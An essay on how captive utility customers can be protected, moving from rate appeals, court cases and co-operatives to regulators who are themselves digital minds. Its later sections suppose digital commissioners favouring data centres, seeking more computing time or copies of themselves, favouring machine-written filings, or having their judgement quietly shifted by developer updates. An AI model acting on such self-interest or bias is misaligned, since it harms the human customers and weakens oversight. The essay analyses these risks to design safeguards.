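
A right of appeal can give customers who have no vote some of the protection a vote would provide. In Texas, customers who live outside a city can ask the state commission to review the city's rates if they collect enough signatures. Outside customers of Austin's electricity company did this after an increase in 2012, and the city agreed to lower their rates. The commission doesn't depend on Austin's voters, so it had no reason to favour those voters over outside customers.

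Some people outside a city can't get service at any price. In 2014, Jacqueline MacDonald Gibson and colleagues found that, in areas around the towns of Wake County, North Carolina, a 10-point increase in the Black share of a block's population raised the odds that it lacked municipal water by about 4 percent. This is a small effect in one county. The disparity was more extreme in Coal Run, a mostly Black neighbourhood near Zanesville, Ohio, where residents hauled water or collected rain for decades while white neighbours had mains. In 2008 a federal jury awarded the Coal Run residents nearly $11 million.

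The surcharges are good evidence that elected officials shift costs onto customers who can't vote for them, even when those customers are fellow humans who live nearby. They also show that the overcharging can stay moderate. But people in Coal Run and outside Austin could vote for a state or federal government with authority over the city. If digital minds were a majority of the whole country, human customers would have no higher government to appeal to.

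### The sewers of Shaw

Living inside the city limits did not protect the Black residents of Shaw, Mississippi. They outnumbered white residents by about 1,500 to 1,000, but Mississippi had kept nearly all its Black citizens from voting until 1965. In *Hawkins v. Town of Shaw* (1971), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court for the South, found that Black families lived in 97 percent of the homes without sewers and nearly 98 percent of the homes on unpaved streets. The town had put its brighter street lights only in white neighbourhoods.

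The town said it had paved the busiest streets first and had acted for practical reasons. The trial judge accepted this, but the appeals court disagreed and ordered the town to produce a plan to equalise services. The appeals court didn't require proof that officials had meant to discriminate, because the results were so unequal and the town had no compelling reason for them.

In *Washington v. Davis* (1976), the U.S. Supreme Court explicitly disagreed with that part of *Hawkins*, along with similar decisions. It held that a law or policy violates the constitutional guarantee of equal protection only if it has a discriminatory purpose. A town whose AI system ranked repairs by economic value might leave human districts until last without anyone intending it, and under the later rule the residents would probably lose an equal protection case.

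Shaw's Black residents could also point to white families in the town who had sewers. Digital minds don't need sewers. If a city they governed let its whole sewer system decay, it would be treating everyone equally, and an argument for equal service would not help the human residents, the only ones who needed sewers.

### A right to water

A constitution can avoid that difficulty by giving people a right to essential goods themselves. South Africa's gives everyone a right of access to sufficient food and water. A bare majority in Parliament can't repeal this right, because changing it requires the support of two-thirds of the National Assembly and six of the nine provinces. The state's duty is limited to taking reasonable measures, within its available resources, to achieve the right progressively.

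The Constitutional Court decided how much protection this gave in *Mazibuko v. City of Johannesburg* (2009). Lindiwe Mazibuko and four other residents of Phiri, a poor part of Soweto, had been paying a flat charge for unlimited water. The city was losing a lot of water there through leaks and unpaid bills, so it installed prepaid meters. Each property received 6,000 litres a month free, after which the meter shut off the water until someone bought credit.

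The free allowance gives each person in a household of eight 25 litres a day, or half that if sixteen people share the property. The residents asked for 50 litres per person. The first court granted this and ruled the meters unlawful, but an appeals court reduced the amount to 42 litres.

The Constitutional Court gave them neither. Justice O'Regan wrote for a unanimous court that judges were badly placed to say how much water was sufficient, and that the elected branches should decide. The court asked instead whether the city's policy was reasonable, and found that it was. It also held that a prepaid meter only suspended the supply, so the city didn't have to follow the procedure for disconnecting a customer.

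Critics of the decision say that a right to water with no minimum gives a thirsty person little to enforce. The best reply is that the lawsuit still made the city explain its policy in public, and the city increased the allowance for some poor households during the case. Requiring a public explanation helps when officials worry about being embarrassed in front of voters, but a government that didn't depend on human voters could explain its policy carefully without changing it.

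A right to a fixed amount, such as 50 litres a day, would leave less to a judge's view of what is reasonable. It would still depend on the majority to leave the clause alone, appoint judges who would apply it, and pay for the pumps. The court in *Mazibuko* deferred to a government elected by people who drink water, and it would have much less reason to defer to one elected by digital minds.

### Customers who own the wires

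Customers can also protect themselves by owning the supplier. In the mid-1930s only about one American farm in ten had electricity, because power companies expected to lose money on rural lines. Farmers formed co-operatives, borrowed from a new federal agency and built the lines themselves. Electric co-operatives now serve about 42 million people. Each member has one vote in board elections, however much electricity she buys, and the co-operative returns surplus revenue to its members.

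A co-operative has no outside shareholders who profit from high prices, so its members need a commission much less than a private company's customers do. Because each member has one vote, a data centre using half the electricity can't outvote the households. But this safeguard would fail if every digital mind in the data centre could join as a separate member. The co-operative could limit votes to one per home, if the law allowed it.

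Co-operative members have to use their votes. The Institute for Local Self-Reliance, which campaigns for community ownership, reported in 2016 that in nearly three-quarters of electric co-operatives, fewer than a tenth of members voted. At Pedernales, a large Texas co-operative, members had little real choice of directors for years, and in 2010 a jury convicted the former general manager of stealing from it. The members then had competitive elections, which improved matters.

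Most co-operatives buy much of their power from others. If a co-operative spends 5 cents on delivery and buys power for 5 cents, its members pay 10. If wholesale sellers raise their price to 15 cents, the members pay 20, the same as they would pay a private monopolist. Many co-operatives jointly own power plants, which gives them some protection, but those plants still need fuel, spare parts and a connection to the wider grid. A rural water co-operative with its own well is more independent, though it has to buy electricity for the pump.

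Ownership gives captive customers stronger protection under the American constitution than a right to a reasonable rate does. A legislature can repeal that right, but it has to compensate the customers if it takes their wires. A majority that wanted the network could still take it by paying the members its market value, and they would again be customers with only one supplier.

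## Regulators who are themselves digital minds

Even customers who keep their votes and legal rights depend on officials to apply the law, and those officials may come to rely on AI. Human commissioners could use AI tools to read filings and draft orders while still voting on the rates themselves. Digital minds could also take over the commission's staff jobs or its seats.

A digital mind would have interests of its own, so it could want one side to win, whereas an AI tool can be wrong or biased but has nothing to gain from the result. A digital mind would also be harder to remove than a tool, which a human commission can stop using.

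### What agencies use now

The AI systems that agencies have announced so far are tools, most of them modest. On 6 August 2026, South Carolina's utility commission added an assistant to its website that answers questions about cases, hearing dates and published orders (Public Service Commission of South Carolina, *South Carolina Public Service Commission Launches New A.I. Assistant on Agency Website*, 2026). The Federal Communications Commission, which regulates telephone companies and broadcasters, uses AI to make its own operations run more smoothly, according to a senior official (Cole, *FCC Using AI To Modernize Operations, Says Top Legal Aide*, 2026). In July 2025, Virginia began using AI to search its regulations for outdated or needlessly burdensome rules.

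That year, the Department of Government Efficiency, which President Trump created to cut spending, used an AI tool to pick out Veterans Affairs contracts to cancel. ProPublica found that the tool sometimes read only the first 10,000 characters of a contract and invented its value.

The parties to utility cases have better tools. HData (2026), a software company, says a utility may receive thousands of written questions in a major case, and sells a program that drafts the answers. It says utilities, regulators and consumer advocates all use its platform. In October, Permeta (2026) launched a test version of a service that lets users search more than 500,000 FERC filings through Claude, ChatGPT or Copilot for $200 a month. FERC is not involved. These descriptions come from the vendors, but they suggest that a commission could soon use a model to assess filings that the same model helped write.

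None of these announcements gives an AI system a role in deciding cases, and no state commission appears to have said publicly that it allows this. Staff could still be using AI in unannounced ways. A legislature could find out by requiring commissions to file the kind of inventory that New York now requires from utilities, as WXXI News reported.

### Advice that commissioners follow

Keeping the final vote with people protects customers only if those people sometimes reject the AI's advice. *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* (2026) describes hiring experiments in which people worked with a moderately biased AI system and copied its racial preferences almost exactly, whichever group it favoured.

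Commissioners would probably notice if an AI adviser recommended a 20 percent return on equity, but they might miss a recommendation of 10.5 percent when 10 was right, because human experts disagree by more than that. For the example electricity company with a $1,000 million rate base, the extra half point would cost customers about $3.2 million a year. Commissioners could guard against this by writing down the return they think is fair before they see the AI's figure.

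### The case for digital commissioners

Some human commissioners hope to work for the utility later, and those who run for office need campaign money. A digital commissioner might have neither reason to favor the utility, but it might want other things, such as more computing time or the right to run more copies of itself. The law would have to ban utilities from offering these as strictly as it bans them from offering cash.

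A digital commissioner could also read everything filed in a case. Vermont's commission had 27 staff for all the industries it regulates, too few to check thousands of answers against a utility's accounts in every case. Justin Grady of the Kansas commission told HPPR that someone could load confidential files into a language model and ask it to find the weaknesses in a filing. He was warning about leaks, but a commission would benefit from doing the same on its own secure system.

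People could also rerun a digital commissioner's decisions, as they could an AI-run supplier's. An auditor could replace only the name of the utility's owner and see whether the allowed return changed. This need not be expensive. *Same Text, Different Filename* (2026), a study of language models grading essays and other texts, found their scores steady enough that more than 12 runs per text added little.

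The most ambitious argument is that developers could train AI officials to obey the law. *Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) proposes that AI agents in government should have legal duties about as broad as a person's and refuse illegal orders, even from the officials they work for. Older proposals required programmers to translate each law into code, which O'Keefe and colleagues think is no longer necessary because current models can read and reason about ordinary legal language fairly reliably. They warn that a government staffed by AI agents without this training would be much more prone to tyranny, since such agents may be more willing than human employees to carry out unlawful orders. *AI Agents Must Follow the Law* (O'Keefe and Ramakrishnan, 2025) calls for officials to verify that agents obey the law before giving them government power.

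Training a digital commissioner to follow the law would help captive customers in some situations. The commissioner would refuse to meet a utility in secret, and would refuse a governor's order to skip a hearing. But most of the money in a rate case depends on choices that are lawful either way. For example, a commission could often defend a return of either 9.5 or 10.5 percent. Training to follow the law doesn't determine which the commissioner should choose, or prevent it from choosing for a bad reason.

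O'Keefe and colleagues would give AI agents duties without making them full legal persons. Hernandez Delgado (2025), in *The Law-Following AI Framework*, critically examines that idea and compares it with existing legal arrangements, including one in Spain. The idea suits a tool better than a digital mind with a seat on a commission, because such a mind might claim rights, such as a right to contest its dismissal. More than forty scholars discussed law-following AI at a workshop in August 2025, but the Institute for Law & AI's *Proceedings of the 2025 Workshop on Law-Following AI* (2026) does not try to state a consensus.

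### A regulator that uses electricity

A human commissioner is usually a captive customer herself, with the same water main and electricity rates as her neighbours, whereas a digital commissioner does not need drinking water and uses electricity the way a data centre does.

A digital commissioner that ran on data-centre power would share households' interest in a smaller total electricity bill, because both gain when the utility's revenue requirement falls. Their interests would conflict when the commission divided that bill among customers. In the earlier example of wires that cost $60 million a year, households paid $24 million or $30 million depending on how the commission classified the cost, and the commissioner would gain if they paid $30 million. It would also have an interest in how much new data centres pay for power plants, and in who loses power first in a shortage. The danger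 with water is that it would have no interest in the service at all.

A commissioner that is a digital mind might have only a small personal stake in electricity rates. If it used one kilowatt around the clock, it would consume 8,760 kilowatt-hours a year, a little less than a household that uses 800 a month, and would save about $88 a year if the rate fell by a cent per kilowatt-hour. Its stake would be much larger if it wanted to run thousands of copies of itself or cared about the costs of digital minds in general.

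American courts already disqualify decision-makers with too much to gain. In *Tumey v. Ohio* (1927), the Supreme Court reversed a conviction because the mayor who tried the case received $12 only if he convicted. In *Gibson v. Berryhill* (1973), it accepted a finding that Alabama's optometry board, whose members were all in independent practice, could not fairly judge optometrists who worked for a company. A commission of digital minds deciding what data centres should pay seems to have a similar conflict of interest, because digital minds run in data centres.

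A rule disqualifying any commissioner with a stake in rates would disqualify people too, since human commissioners pay household rates. Courts have usually regarded a customer's ordinary stake as too small to matter. In 1976 the Fourth Circuit held that a judge could stay on a utility's case even though he was a customer who might get a small refund. Digital commissioners could cite that decision. The better distinction is between a commissioner who would save a few dollars and one whose whole group would benefit at everyone else's expense.

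Recusal also works only if someone else can decide the case. In 1980 the Supreme Court ruled on changes Congress had made to the pay of all federal judges, even though its own members' pay was at stake, because no federal judge was free of the conflict. If digital minds held every seat on a commission, they could use the same argument to stay on a case. A legislature could avoid this by reserving some seats for humans and letting only those members divide costs between homes and data centres. Data-centre owners would fairly object that the human members also had a conflict of interest. A cost-allocation formula fixed by statute would answer both objections, though it would be slow to change.

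### A taste for machine-written text

At a rate hearing, an AI commissioner might give more weight to a utility filing written by a language model than to a household's own letter because of how the filing was written.

Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, tested whether language models favour machine-written text. They collected 459 product advertisements, scientific abstracts and film summaries written by people, and had five language models write their own versions. The same models then chose between the human and machine versions of each item, presented in both orders. For comparison, 13 research assistants made similar choices without knowing who had written what.

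| Item and model that wrote it | People chose machine version | Models chose machine version |
|---|---|---|
| Products, GPT-4 | 36% | 89% |
| Abstracts, GPT-4 | 61% | 78% |
| Films, GPT-4 | 58% | 70% |
| Products, GPT-3.5 | 29% | 66% |
| Abstracts, GPT-3.5 | 49% | 60% |
| Films, GPT-3.5 | 57% | 56% |

People preferred the machine versions about as often as the models did only for GPT-3.5's film summaries, which suggests that quality alone doesn't explain the models' preferences. The gap between the models and people was largest for products, at 53 percentage points when GPT-4 wrote the advertisement.

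Thirteen people, with only six judging each type of text, are a weak basis for measuring human taste. A critic suggested that the models might just be recognising effective writing. Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025) replied in *Reply to Yu et al* that they had included the human judges to test this, and agreed that a larger group was needed. They also accepted that the models might be reacting to a familiar style rather than to the author's identity. In either case, a household that writes its own letter would be at the same disadvantage.

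#### Do models prefer their own text?

*LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations* (2024) found that models rated their own summaries above others that people judged equally good. All three models tested could pick out their own text more than half the time. When the researchers used training to change how well models recognised their own writing, the preference rose and fell with that ability.

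Later work found a smaller effect. Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, reproduced four earlier studies with an extra check. A model that can't solve a problem may vote for its own wrong answer because it can't tell which answer is right, so they replaced that answer with another model's wrong answer and compared the votes. Only 51 percent of the earlier findings remained statistically significant. On one reading test, Llama 4 Scout had favoured its own wrong answers 35.3 percent of the time, but only 6.5 percentage points of that depended on the answers being its own.

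Laurito and colleagues' data also show little sign that models favour their own text. Żatuchin (2026), in *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, reanalysed 21,828 of their models' choices and found that a model chose its own text only 1.9 points more often than expected, which could be chance. An effect of 5 points would almost certainly have shown up in the data. Żatuchin runs a company that measures how AI systems describe brands, and says readers should take that into account, but anyone can recompute the result from the public data. The models seem to like machine-written text whichever model wrote it.

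#### From essays to rate cases

None of these experiments involved a utility rate. In Laurito and colleagues' tests, a model chose between two short texts about the same thing, whereas a commissioner hears conflicting evidence, reads the cross-examination and has to set a rate. Nobody knows how a 53-point gap in choosing advertisements would translate into cents per kilowatt-hour. If every party used AI to write, the preference might also cancel out. The models were also old, though *Language Models Embody and Amplify Human Cognitive Distortions* argues that many biases have grown with each generation.

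Studies of academic peer review are somewhat closer, because the reviewer has to weigh an argument. In *LLM-REVal* (2025), several models acting as reviewers scored machine-written papers above human-written ones. When people compared 15 pairs with the largest gaps in score, they preferred the human-written paper in 56.7 percent of cases and the machine-written one in 33.3 percent. *Style over Substance?* (2026) found that changing a paper's wording could change an AI reviewer's verdict even when the research stayed the same.

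The nearest test to a tribunal used the written exam for candidates to Poland's National Board of Appeal, which hears disputes over public contracts. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), language models took the exam, and both the human examiners and GPT-4o graded their answers. GPT-4o roughly agreed with the examiners about style. But although it had the marking criteria and the correct legal analysis, it gave much higher marks for substance and overlooked many of the legal and logical errors they had found. This was one exam with an older model as the grader, but an AI commissioner that missed weak reasoning in a utility's brief would cost customers money.

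Generosity is a related problem, because a utility usually asks for more than it needs. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" or "suitable for publication" in 47 of Llama's 50 reviews, 16 of GPT's 50, and 44 of 192 by humans. The difference between Llama and GPT suggests that choosing the model carefully can reduce this bias.

#### Rules against the bias

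A rule instructing an AI commissioner to be impartial would probably achieve little. *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) repeated six experiments with an instruction to be neutral and unbiased. The models' preference for themselves stayed the same in five and fell slightly in the sixth.

Labelling AI-written filings could create a new bias. In *The human-authorship halo* (2025), models judging literary style chose machine-written passages about half the time when they didn't know who had written them, 39.6 percent of the time when a plain label identified the passages as AI-written, and 62.7 percent of the time when the label falsely credited a person. The effect can also depend on the document. *Same Text, Different Filename* reports that Claude gave one text a higher score when the label named a rival model, while Gemini gave a different text a lower score.

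A better rule would remove submitters' names and have software rewrite every submission in the same plain style before the AI commissioner reads it. Żatuchin cites an experiment in which putting both answers into one style cut models' preference for their own answers by a third to a half. The original would have to stay in the record, because rewriting could drop an important qualification. Households could also get free help with drafting, but they should be able to get a fair hearing without a machine's help.

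### When every commission runs the same model

Fifty human commissions make different mistakes. If each sets returns half a percentage point off, some too high and some too low, the average error across the country would typically be only about 0.07 points. But if all fifty rely on one model that sets returns half a point too high, every customer overpays.

Human commissions are not fully independent of one another. They look at one another's decisions, and across the country the returns they allow have been slow to follow interest rates down. Sharing a model among commissions would still make things worse, because a utility could practise on the model in a way it can't on a human commissioner. The company could buy access to the same model, try a thousand versions of its filing and submit the one that won the highest return.

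Using different models for the commission's staff and its tribunal would make that harder. Suppose each model misses a padded cost 10 percent of the time. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would miss it only 1 percent of the time, but two copies of the same model might both miss it as often as 10 percent. Models from different developers probably fall somewhere between. Żatuchin cites studies in which AI judges favoured models from their own family by 3 to 12 points. Using models from two developers would help with that bias, but would do little about the preference for machine-written text shared by all five models in Laurito and colleagues' study.

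The commission could also choose the tribunal's model at random for each case, after the filing deadline, so that a utility could not tailor its filing to one model. One correction could fix a shared flaw everywhere at once, an advantage over human commissions, but customers would seldom get back what they had already overpaid.

### Findings that people cannot check

A digital commission could explain every decision at length, but its explanation might not match its actual reason for choosing a figure. It might also base the figure on a model of the network too complicated for any person to follow.

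Customers could appeal to a human court, but American judges usually ask only whether the record supports a commission's findings. That limited review works when a judge can spot a gap in the reasoning. But a digital commission could find some support in the record for almost any plausible number, and a judge with two or three clerks could not check 5,000 pages of calculations.

The court would do better to have the decision rerun. If a utility had won a higher return after submitting a consultant's report, the court could have the system decide again without the report or with a corrected version. As with an AI-run supplier, this works only if the law requires the commission to keep the system and everything it read. The rerun would have to use the actual case, because a system that treated a hundred old filings fairly might still misjudge a new one because of a single phrase.

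A judge can use reruns to find out what changed the result, but not to determine what the right rate was. A legislature could therefore require a digital commission to use methods that a human expert can recompute, such as the ordinary revenue-requirement formula. This might make the rates somewhat less accurate, but people could catch a large mistake.

Court appeals provide no check on regulators who are digital minds if the judges are digital minds too. Even with human judges, appeals would help investors more than customers, because investors have a constitutional right to a fair return.

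### Whoever trains the regulator

The company that trains or updates a digital commissioner can influence its decisions without appearing at a hearing. An update that raised every allowed return by a tenth of a percentage point would be hard to notice. For utilities with a combined rate base of $1 trillion, financed like the example company, it would cost customers about $630 million a year, which is probably more than a bribe to one official could obtain.

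A developer could change a digital commissioner's judgement without the commissioner knowing. Human regulators also depend on others, since governors appoint them and legislatures set their budgets. But a governor who wants a human commissioner to favour a utility has to persuade her, and she can refuse or tell a reporter.

Bias rules would have to cover the developer as well as the commissioner. A law could bar any company from supplying a regulator's AI if it also owned a utility or bought large amounts of power. This would be hard to apply, because nearly every leading AI developer needs data centres, which use a lot of power. Alternatively, the state could keep its own copy of a model and control when it changes. Before accepting an update, the commission could run the old and new versions on the same past cases and publish any difference in the resulting rates.

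That comparison would reveal a later change but not a bias that was there from the start. A second model from another developer might expose such a bias, unless both developers had the same interest. Training the commissioner to follow the law would help if someone gave it an openly illegal order, but much less if an update shifted its decisions within the range the law allows.

### Human seats and a human advocate

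Two human members on a commission of five could lose every contested vote. They could still write dissents, which would give a court a human explanation of what might be wrong with an order. To have more power, they would need a veto, for example through a law requiring at least one human vote for any increase in household rates.

A veto can block a bad increase, but it can't force a cut when the utility's costs have fallen. A utility whose costs had really risen could also sue for higher rates and probably win. The human members would need their own human staff. If their only advice came from the system they were supposed to check, they might copy its mistakes, as people did in the hiring experiments.

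A human consumer advocate can act where the holder of a reserved seat can't. Connecticut's consumer counsel joined the attorney general in asking for a review of how utilities use AI, according to WSHU's *Tong calls for review of AI use by CT utility companies* (2026). Under a digital commission, the same office could argue against moving costs from data centres to homes, request reruns and take the results to court. It could also compare cases with advocates in other states to find a flaw that no single case would reveal.

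The advocate would need money and equal access to the commission's AI system. An office that spent $1 million on the example company's rate case would pay for itself if it cut the $328.3 million bill by a third of one percent. The advocate could use AI to keep up with the paperwork, as PJ Wilson's solar association in Puerto Rico did. Wilson told pv magazine USA that he was finishing a tool to transcribe and summarise recordings of regulatory hearings.

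Human customers should still run the advocate's office, and its funding should not depend on the commission. A small fixed charge on every utility bill would be safer than an annual grant, since a legislature that no longer needed human votes could quietly end a grant by leaving it out of the budget.
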